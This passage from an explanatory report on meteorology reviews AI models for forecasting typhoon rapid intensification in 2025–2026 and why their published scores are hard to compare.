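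The threat eased in the autumn but did not end. On 21 September the Observatory expected another storm to head for the seas east of Luzon, but its later path was uncertain (星島頭條). By 7 October the Observatory thought a direct hit on Hong Kong was unlikely for the rest of the month, because the South China Sea was cooling and high pressure had settled over the region, according to 星島日報's *天文台剖析10月風暴襲港機會 西北太平洋風暴活躍 外遊市民須留意* (2026). On 2 December, forecasts still showed that a low might approach the central and northern South China Sea the next week (星島頭條, *天氣︱天文台預告12月初異常溫暖可破紀錄 或有低壓區下周靠近南海中北部 隨時「雷伊2.0」？*, 2026).

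### Scores for the 2026 storms

SIAT's June announcement came too early to include results from the season. The Observatory's reviews of July and August don't include scores for the model, the number of warnings it gave, or how many were right.

The Observatory and the National Meteorological Centre could calculate such a score from the forecasts they have been receiving since late May. They would need to keep all the original forecasts, including each "no", and compare them with the best tracks once those are ready. Running the centre's XGBoost model on the same storms would show whether SIAT's model adds anything to what the centre already had.

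One season would not be enough to establish the model's false alarm ratio firmly. Its earlier rates imply that 15 of a season's 33 warnings would be wrong. With that result, the true ratio could be anywhere from 28% to 62%, even if every warning were independent. Hong Kong's own experience would provide far less evidence, since by early September Noul was the only storm near the city for which the model's forecast could have made much difference.

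## Other AI methods for typhoon intensity, 2025 to 2026

Researchers published several other AI systems for typhoon intensity in 2025 and 2026. Some, like the SIAT model, only warn of rapid intensification. Others forecast wind speed, from which a forecaster can tell whether rapid intensification is likely. Their developers tested them with different storms, thresholds and kinds of data, so the published scores are hard to compare.

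### Comparing a storm with ten known cases

In January 2025, a team at the Institute of Oceanology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a "contrastive" method. It takes in two storms, a new one and a past one that intensified rapidly, and estimates how alike they are, whereas an ordinary classifier takes in only one storm.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Scientists Develop New AI Method to Forecast Cyclone Rapid Intensification* (2025) describes a method that compares a new storm with ten known cases of rapid intensification. A neural network turns each storm's satellite images and atmospheric and ocean data into a short list of numbers, which work like coordinates on a map. The program then measures the distance between the new storm and each known case. With only two coordinates, a known case at (3, 4) would be 1 away from a new storm at (3, 5) and 10 away from one at (9, 12).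 The program forecasts rapid intensification if the new storm is close to more than five of the ten cases.

Training on pairs helps with the shortage of rapid-intensification cases. Suppose a record holds 100 rapid cases and 1,900 ordinary ones. The rapid cases can form 4,950 pairs with each other and 190,000 with ordinary cases, so the developers can train the network on equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. But these pairs all draw on the same 100 rapid cases, so they add no new information about how storms intensify.

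Wang and colleagues tested the method on 1,149 periods from western North Pacific storms in 2020 and 2021. In their abstract, they report a detection rate of 92.3% and a probability of false detection of 8.9%. Li and colleagues at Zhejiang University quote the published result as 91.0% and 9.4%, with a false alarm ratio of 58.7%. Both sets of figures fit a test with 78 cases of rapid intensification. The method would have caught 72 of them and raised 95 false alarms by the abstract's figures, or caught 71 and raised 101 by those Li and colleagues quote.

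Between 57 and 59% of the contrastive method's warnings were therefore wrong, compared with 45% for the SIAT model. The academy announced that the method reduced false alarms to 8.9%, but that figure is the share of ordinary cases that wrongly received a warning. The method's detection rate is still far higher than the SIAT model's 41%, and its critical success index works out at about 0.4.

Wang and colleagues trained the network on reanalysis data. The Chinese Academy of Sciences reports that the network's accuracy was comparable when they ran it with ECMWF forecasts instead, as a forecaster would have to.

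### An attempt to reproduce it

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published their attempt to rebuild the contrastive method. Their version reached similar detection rates only by wrongly flagging about half of the cases without rapid intensification. The last column of the table applies each rate to the mix of cases in the original test.

| Version | Caught | Ordinary cases wrongly flagged | False alarms per 100 real cases |
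|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 91.0% | 9.4% | about 130 |
| Rebuilt, known cases include the test years | 87.9% | 46.5% | about 640 |
| Rebuilt, known cases end in 2019 | 92.4% | 54.9% | about 750 |
| Rebuilt on the structure of the released code | 90.9% | 51.8% | about 710 |

Li and colleagues tried every threshold from one vote in ten to all ten, and none came near the published combination. They also calculated how well the network would have to separate the two groups to achieve it. Their measure is the chance that a random case of rapid intensification scores higher than a random ordinary case, so guessing gives 0.5. Under a standard assumption about how the scores are distributed, the published result would need about 0.97. The rebuilt versions reached 0.71 to 0.75, and a plain classifier with the same inputs reached 0.854.

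The rebuilt networks seem to have memorised their training pairs. Their training error fell almost to zero, but their performance on other storms peaked after one or two passes through the data and then declined. The plain classifier followed the same pattern, so the pairing was not the only cause.

The published scores may still be correct. The released code left out the data preparation steps and contradicted the published description in two places, so Li and colleagues had to make some choices themselves. They also used their own satellite archive and a different set of test records, 1,057 instead of the original 1,149, and they were presenting a competing model. Even so, results that other researchers cannot reproduce from a method's description and code are weak evidence, and the gap between the published and reproduced scores is very large. Running the original trained network on its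 original data would settle the question.

### CausalVisionRI

Li and colleagues' system, CausalVisionRI, estimates the probability of rapid intensification in the next 24 hours. It combines up to five infrared images from the past day, 21 measurements of the storm and its surroundings over the same period, and a "causal graph", a map of which conditions appear to influence others.

The graph is based on 12,647 six-hourly records of 522 storms between 2000 and 2017. For each pair of conditions, a program tested whether one still helped to predict the other after accounting for the rest. For example, storms might strengthen more in moist air only because moist air is more common over warm water. In that case, storms in moist and dry air over equally warm water would strengthen by the same amount, and the program would drop the link from moisture to strengthening.

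The finished graph has 87 links. Only the storm's current wind speed and the heat stored in the ocean roughly 200 to 900 kilometres from its centre link directly to the change in wind speed over the next 24 hours. Storms gained about 7 knots more in a day when that heat was one standard deviation higher, and about 5 knots less when wind shear was one standard deviation higher.

The graph constrains the network in two ways. One part of the network can pass information only along the 87 links. Training also penalises forecasts that respond in the wrong direction to any of eight conditions. For example, it penalises the network if raising the shear in a training case increases the forecast wind change.

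Treating the links as causal assumes that no unmeasured condition affects both variables in a link. Li and colleagues checked their estimates in several ways, and the ocean heat estimates failed a check that used only storms far from land. A warmer core was associated with less strengthening on average but a higher chance of rapid intensification. The training penalty uses only the link with average strengthening.

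Although the system is named for its graph, removing that part of the network lowered the skill score by only 0.032, about a fifth of the system's lead over the best version of the older American formula that Li and colleagues rebuilt. Nearly all of the graph's benefit came in 2020 and 2021, soon after the period it was built from. From 2022 on, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

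### What its scores mean

In the test on 3,004 records from 2020 to 2024, CausalVisionRI had a detection rate of 0.680, a probability of false detection of 0.095 and a false alarm ratio of 0.635. It wrongly forecast rapid intensification in only 9.5% of the records where none occurred, but those records were so numerous that the false alarms made up 63.5% of its forecasts of rapid intensification.

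| | Rapid intensification happened | It did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System warned | 151 | 263 | 414 |
| System did not warn | 71 | 2,519 | 2,590 |
| Total | 222 | 2,782 | 3,004 |

The same 263 false alarms appear in both measures. They are 9.5% of the 2,782 ordinary cases and 63.5% of the 414 warnings.

These counts depend on a cut-off, because the system gives a probability and Li and colleagues counted anything from 22.5% up as a warning. The Brier skill score judges the probabilities themselves. It compares their average squared error with that of a forecaster who always gives the long-term frequency, here 7.91%:

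skill = 1 − (system's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score).

The baseline forecaster's error is (1 − 0.0791)² = 0.848 when rapid intensification happens and 0.0791² = 0.006 when it does not. Rapid intensification happened in 7.39% of the test cases, so the average is

0.0739 × 0.848 + 0.9261 × 0.006 = 0.068.

A skill score of 0.259 means that the system reduced this error by about 26%, to 0.051. The score is 0 for forecasts that only match the baseline and 1 for perfect forecasts. The rebuilt American formula scored at most 0.105 on the same records.

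Li and colleagues say that 0.259 is the highest such score for the western North Pacific in a test that uses only past years to forecast later ones. The closest earlier results came from tests that could also use later years to forecast earlier ones. *Improving tropical cyclone rapid intensification forecasts with satellite measurements* (Eusebi, Su and colleagues, 2025), which reported one of these results, added sea-surface salinity to the usual predictors. Salinity affects how the upper ocean forms layers, and so how much heat a strengthening storm can draw from it.

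The protocol was also strict because Li and colleagues chose a group of five networks before the test and kept it as their main result, even though a group of six scored 0.279. The main weakness is still the test's use of best tracks and reanalysis data.

### FNV3: learning peak winds from storm records

Google DeepMind's FNV3 forecasts global weather, including the wind speed of tropical cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes it under the name WeatherNext Cyclones. It starts from ECMWF's analysis on the same coarse grid as the global models that the Hong Kong Observatory runs, but it largely avoids their tendency to underestimate typhoon intensity.

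It does so by learning from two kinds of data at once. The first is about 20 terabytes of global weather analyses, which underestimate the strongest winds. The second is about 10 megabytes of best-track records for nearly 5,000 storms, which give each storm's estimated peak wind.

A network that works on maps cannot use a list of storms directly, so the developers turned the list into maps. On one map they placed a smooth bump at each storm's centre, with a height of

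E = exp(−d² ÷ 2ℓ²),

where d is the distance from the centre and ℓ is 120 kilometres. The bump is 1 at the centre, 0.61 at 120 kilometres and 0.14 at 240. On another map they filled a disc around the centre with the storm's best-track wind, and they left the rest of that map out of the training. To make a forecast, a tracking program follows the bumps and reads the wind at each centre. Even if the eyewall is blurred on the ordinary wind map, the separate map can show a peak of 120 knots.

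FNV3 also produces many different forecasts instead of one average. For each pair of forecasts x₁ and x₂ and an outcome y, the training program uses the penalty

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

The first part raises the penalty for error, and the second lowers it for spread between the forecasts. If a storm is equally likely to have winds of 20 or 50 m/s, a forecast of 35 gives the lowest average squared error. Under FNV3's penalty, two forecasts of 35 always score 15. If the network instead outputs 20 or 50 at random each time, three of the four possible pairs score zero and the fourth scores 30, for an average of 7.5. The network therefore gets the lowest average penalty when it forecasts winds that can really happen, each with about its true probability.

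Alet and colleagues compared FNV3's average forecast with HAFS, the newest American regional hurricane model. Three days ahead, FNV3's wind forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate, about as much as physics-based models had improved in ten years. For rapid intensification, they counted how many of FNV3's forecasts predicted it and tried different cut-offs for that count. FNV3 reached a critical success index of 0.5, compared with just under 0.3 for the leading physics-based models. That comparison covered the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, not the ocean around Hong Kong. The 0.5 also appears to come from the cut-off that scored best, whereas a forecaster would have to choose one in advance.

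FNV3's output arrives about six and a half hours after the observations it starts from, so to keep the comparison realistic, Alet and colleagues used the previous run and adjusted it to the storm's latest position and strength. They found that adding FNV3 to the standard American average of intensity models reduced the average's error by 6% overall. At long lead times the standard average did better than FNV3 alone, so the physics-based models still contribute something that FNV3 lacks.

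### Better probabilities are not enough

FNV3's success could come from its training penalty or from the storm records. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on this in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, where they tested GenCast and FGN from Google DeepMind and FourCastNet 3 from Nvidia. All three are AI models that produce many forecasts at once. FGN shares FNV3's basic method and training penalty, but Chalumeau and colleagues took its winds from the ordinary weather maps, not from a separate map of best-track winds.

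The test covered 178 storms, all of which reached hurricane strength. In 2025, FGN predicted storm location better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be compared. It also placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately. But its peak winds were too weak, by about as much as GenCast's, and those of the physics-based ensemble were closer to ECMWF's analysis.

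The developers trained both Google models first on the ERA5 reanalysis and then on newer ECMWF analyses with stronger winds. The models' storms still looked more like those in ERA5 than those in the newer analyses. The models did capture the link between lower pressure and stronger winds, in nearly the same pattern as in the analysis. This suggests that FNV3's strength comes from the best-track winds, and that realistic probabilities alone would not have been enough. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the best-track winds.

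### AIFS-TC: a correction built by a coding agent

AIFS-TC, from August 2026, takes a cheaper route. It leaves ECMWF's AIFS model as it is and adds a correction to its wind forecast. One part of the correction comes from gradient-boosted trees, the same kind of method as the LightGBM classifier in the SIAT model, which use 112 measurements from the forecast and the storm's recent record. The other comes from neural networks that also take in the forecast wind, temperature and humidity around the storm. The final correction is

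0.6 × the trees' average + 0.4 × the networks' average.

If AIFS forecasts 50 knots, the trees suggest adding 35 and the networks 30, the correction is 33 knots and the forecast becomes 83.

An AI coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, built the system in a few hours. According to *AIFS-TC*, one scientist, Anna Allen, set the goal, the permitted data and the scoring method. The agent downloaded the storm records, designed the measurements, trained the models and ran the evaluation. It tended to overcomplicate its solutions, so Allen told it to simplify them, which did not reduce the accuracy. She and her colleagues then checked the results.

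They trained the correction on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on 2025. The table gives the results in knots, averaged over forecasts from 12 hours to seven days ahead. A negative bias means the forecasts were too low on average. Official forecasts from the US National Hurricane Center cover only the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific.

| Storms of 2025 | Measure | AIFS | AIFS-TC | FNV3 | Official |
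|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | error | 28.9 | 10.8 | 10.2 | none |
| | bias | −28.8 | −1.9 | −4.2 | none |
| Western Pacific | error | 22.4 | 9.8 | 9.0 | none |
| | bias | −22.3 | +1.5 | −2.0 | none |
| Atlantic and eastern North Pacific | error | 35.3 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| | bias | −35.3 | −3.2 | −4.5 | +0.6 |
| Rapid intensification, same two oceans | error | 71.1 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
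| | bias | −71.1 | −19.5 | −23.0 | −19.7 |

A correction that needs little computing power cut AIFS's error by more than half in the western Pacific, bringing it close to FNV3's. None of the differences in average error between AIFS-TC, FNV3 and the official forecasts was statistically significant. The human forecasters were at a slight disadvantage because they had to publish before either AI forecast was available.

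In cases of rapid intensification, forecasts from the two AI systems and the human forecasters were all about 20 knots too low. Part of that error is unavoidable because, as with SHIPS, the best single forecast is an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose ten similar storms gain an average of 17.5 knots, and three of them gain 35. Forecasting a gain of 17.5 knots for each storm is as good as the information allows, but the forecast is 17.5 knots too low for those three. A score that covers only the storms that rapidly intensified also ignores false alarms. It is useful for comparing wind forecasts, but it cannot replace a detection rate and a false alarm ratio.

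AIFS-TC did better than FNV3 in selected forecasts of two 2025 typhoons that affected Hong Kong's region. In one forecast of Typhoon Fung-wong, FNV3's predicted intensity was about 25 knots too high, while AIFS-TC closely followed the storm's strengthening and weakening. In a forecast of Typhoon Ragasa, AIFS-TC predicted the slow weakening after the peak, but FNV3 did not. Across the western Pacific, however, FNV3's average error was slightly smaller than AIFS-TC's.

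### Rebuilding the inner core

3DTCR (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a system from Fudan University in Shanghai, reconstructs the whole storm in finer detail, whereas AIFS-TC corrects a single number. It starts from forecasts by FuXi, another of the models that the Observatory runs. It then computes wind, temperature and pressure on a 3-kilometre grid, within a window about 1,000 kilometres wide that moves with the storm.

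The network that fills the window starts from random noise and changes it step by step into a storm that fits FuXi's coarse forecast. It learned to do this from detailed simulations of past storms. In training, it first learned to add detail to ERA5 data, in which the storm is in the right place, and then to handle FuXi's forecasts, in which the storm is often too weak and too smooth.

Liu and colleagues tested 3DTCR on 2,242 forecasts for the western North Pacific in 2024, up to five days ahead. FuXi's typical (root mean square) wind error was 21.5 m/s, and 3DTCR reduced it by 36.5%, to about 13.6 m/s. This was 8.9% lower than the error of ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. 3DTCR's winds were still nearly 7 m/s too weak on average. Winds in the simulations used to train the network were also 4.75 m/s too weak, so more training on those simulations would not remove the whole error.

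3DTCR takes about three minutes on one graphics processor to produce a five-day forecast, while a physics-based simulation of the same moving window takes about 12 hours on 32 ordinary processor cores. But the detail 3DTCR adds is not fed back into FuXi. In the Observatory's hybrid model, a tighter core can produce a stronger storm hours later, because the regional model calculates each state of the storm from the previous one. 3DTCR adds detail to each moment separately, so any strengthening must already be in FuXi's forecast. Liu and colleagues do not report a score for rapid intensification.

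FAST-ML keeps the physics but shrinks it to two equations. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FAST-ML*, use an existing simple model of a storm's wind v and the moisture of its core m, which runs from 0 (dry) to 1 (saturated):

dv/dt = (C ÷ 2h) × [αβV²m³ − (1 − γm³)v²]

dm/dt = (C ÷ 2h) × [(1 − m)v − χSm].

V is the potential intensity, S is the wind shear and χ measures how dry the surrounding air is. The other symbols describe the sea, the air near the surface and the exchange of heat between them. In the first equation, energy from the sea strengthens the wind and friction weakens it. The energy depends on the cube of the core's moisture, so lowering the moisture from 1 to 0.8 cuts the energy by about half. In the second equation, a stronger wind moistens the core, while shear and dry air together dry it.

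The simple model's weak point was its rough estimate of S and χ. Xiao and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate them from the full three-dimensional weather around the storm, then used the model's equations to calculate the wind. For Atlantic storms, this nearly halved the false alarm ratio for rapid intensification without lowering the detection rate. For a few selected storms, the forecasts were comparable to FNV3's. The system gives shear and dryness as separate numbers, so forecasters can also check why the wind is rising. It still needs to be tested on typhoons.

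### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The table compares the SIAT model with the other systems. The model's scores come from Zhang and colleagues, and its threshold comes from SIAT. "Detected" is the probability of detection, and "false" is the false alarm ratio.

| System | Ocean and test years | Threshold in 24 hours | Output | Data used in the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIAT model | Western North Pacific, 2021–2023 | more than 15 m/s | yes or no | real-time estimates and forecasts | detected 41%, false 45% |
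| Contrastive method, as published | Western North Pacific, 2020–2021 | at least 13 m/s | yes or no | reanalysis | detected 91–92%, false 57–59% |
| CausalVisionRI | Western North Pacific, 2020–2024 | at least 30 knots | probability | best tracks and reanalysis | detected 68%, false 64%, Brier skill 0.259 |
| FNV3 | Atlantic and eastern North Pacific, 2023–2025 | at least 30 knots | many forecasts of track and wind | real-time analysis | critical success index up to 0.5 |
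| AIFS-TC | Worldwide, 2025 | none needed | wind and pressure | AIFS forecasts and best tracks | average error 10.8 knots |
| 3DTCR | Western North Pacific, 2024 | none needed | detailed map of the storm | FuXi forecasts | typical error about 26 knots |

Some of these scores measure different things. An average error in knots can't be converted into a detection rate. The two wind errors also differ, because root mean square error gives extra weight to large misses and so comes out higher than average error on the same forecasts.

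The yes-or-no scores also depend on which storm records the researchers used. Li and colleagues compared the American and Chinese records for 2,178 of their cases. The two records agreed on whether rapid intensification had happened in 95.4% of them. With a 30-knot threshold, however, the American record had 209 cases of rapid intensification and the Chinese record 120, with only 114 in common. A model that predicted the American record perfectly would therefore give 209 warnings, and 95 of them would be wrong by the Chinese record. The change of record alone would produce a false alarm ratio of 45%, the same as the SIAT model's in the western North Pacific.

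CausalVisionRI's Brier skill, for example, fell to 0.092 when Li and colleagues scored its probabilities against the Chinese record with the same threshold. That was below the 0.134 of an older published scheme that CausalVisionRI had beaten on the American record.

The choice of cases also affects the false alarm ratio. Rapid intensification made up 7.4% of the cases in Li and colleagues' full test, but 9.6% of the subset that had all the data needed for a comparison with other methods. That higher share by itself lowers every system's false alarm ratio.

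The comparison closest to like-for-like is between the SIAT model and CausalVisionRI, because Li and colleagues give results for each year. Their results for 2021 to 2023, the years of the SIAT test, imply that CausalVisionRI correctly forecast 87 of 133 cases of rapid intensification and gave 147 false alarms. Per 100 real cases, the two models compare as follows:

| 2021–2023, western North Pacific | Caught | False alarms | Critical success index |
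|---|---|---|---|
| SIAT model | 41 | 34 | 0.31 |
| CausalVisionRI | 65 | 111 | 0.31 |

The two models tie on the combined score, but CausalVisionRI catches 24 more cases and raises 77 more false alarms, so it suits users for whom a miss is at least about three times as bad as a false alarm. The tie probably understates the SIAT model's skill, because that model had to use the flawed data available during live forecasting. However, its developers had used 2021 and 2022 for validation, while Li and colleagues had not used any of the three test years during development.

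### What a fair comparison would need

*TCBench* (Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues, 2026) is a public benchmark that removes some of these differences. It uses one storm record, one-minute winds, a 30-knot threshold and a common set of scores, with 2023 as the test year. Most of the global models in it, both AI and physics-based, showed little or no ability to forecast rapid intensification. FNV3 and a corrected version of Pangu-Weather did best.

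However, TCBench does not yet score every model on the same cases. Each model is scored only where its forecast storm matches a real one, and all but one of the models had matches on at most half of the possible occasions. The error scores therefore do not penalise a model for losing track of weak storms. Gomez and colleagues also warn that the corrected Pangu-Weather looks better than it should, partly because it started from reanalysis data and partly because their method leaves out some of its false alarms.

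A fair test of the SIAT model would compare every system on the same storms at the same hours, and count a missing forecast as a forecast of no rapid intensification. Each system would use only the data that had reached forecasters by a fixed deadline. The organisers would score all the systems against the American record and again against the Chinese one, to see whether the ranking changed. The test could also include FNV3 and AIFS-TC, since a forecast rise of 30 knots in a day is a forecast of rapid intensification.

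A fair comparison would also require the systems to wrongly flag the same share of cases. If rapid intensification makes up 7% of cases, the SIAT model wrongly flags about 2.6% of the others, and CausalVisionRI about 9.5%. Li and colleagues could raise CausalVisionRI's cut-off until its share matched the SIAT model's, then compare how many real cases each system caught. Alternatively, the SIAT team could loosen its model's threshold by accepting two votes out of four.

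Part of this could be done now. Li and colleagues have released their list of cases and their system's forecasts, and the SIAT team used neither 2023 nor 2024 for training or validation. The list includes 1,117 cases from those two years, 99 of them rapid intensification. The 2026 season would be a better test, because the SIAT model has been running on live data since late May and nobody could have adjusted a system to fit storms that had not yet formed. However, a season has only about 44 cases of rapid intensification. Even if all of them were independent, they would be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 41% from one of 65%, but not from one of 50%.
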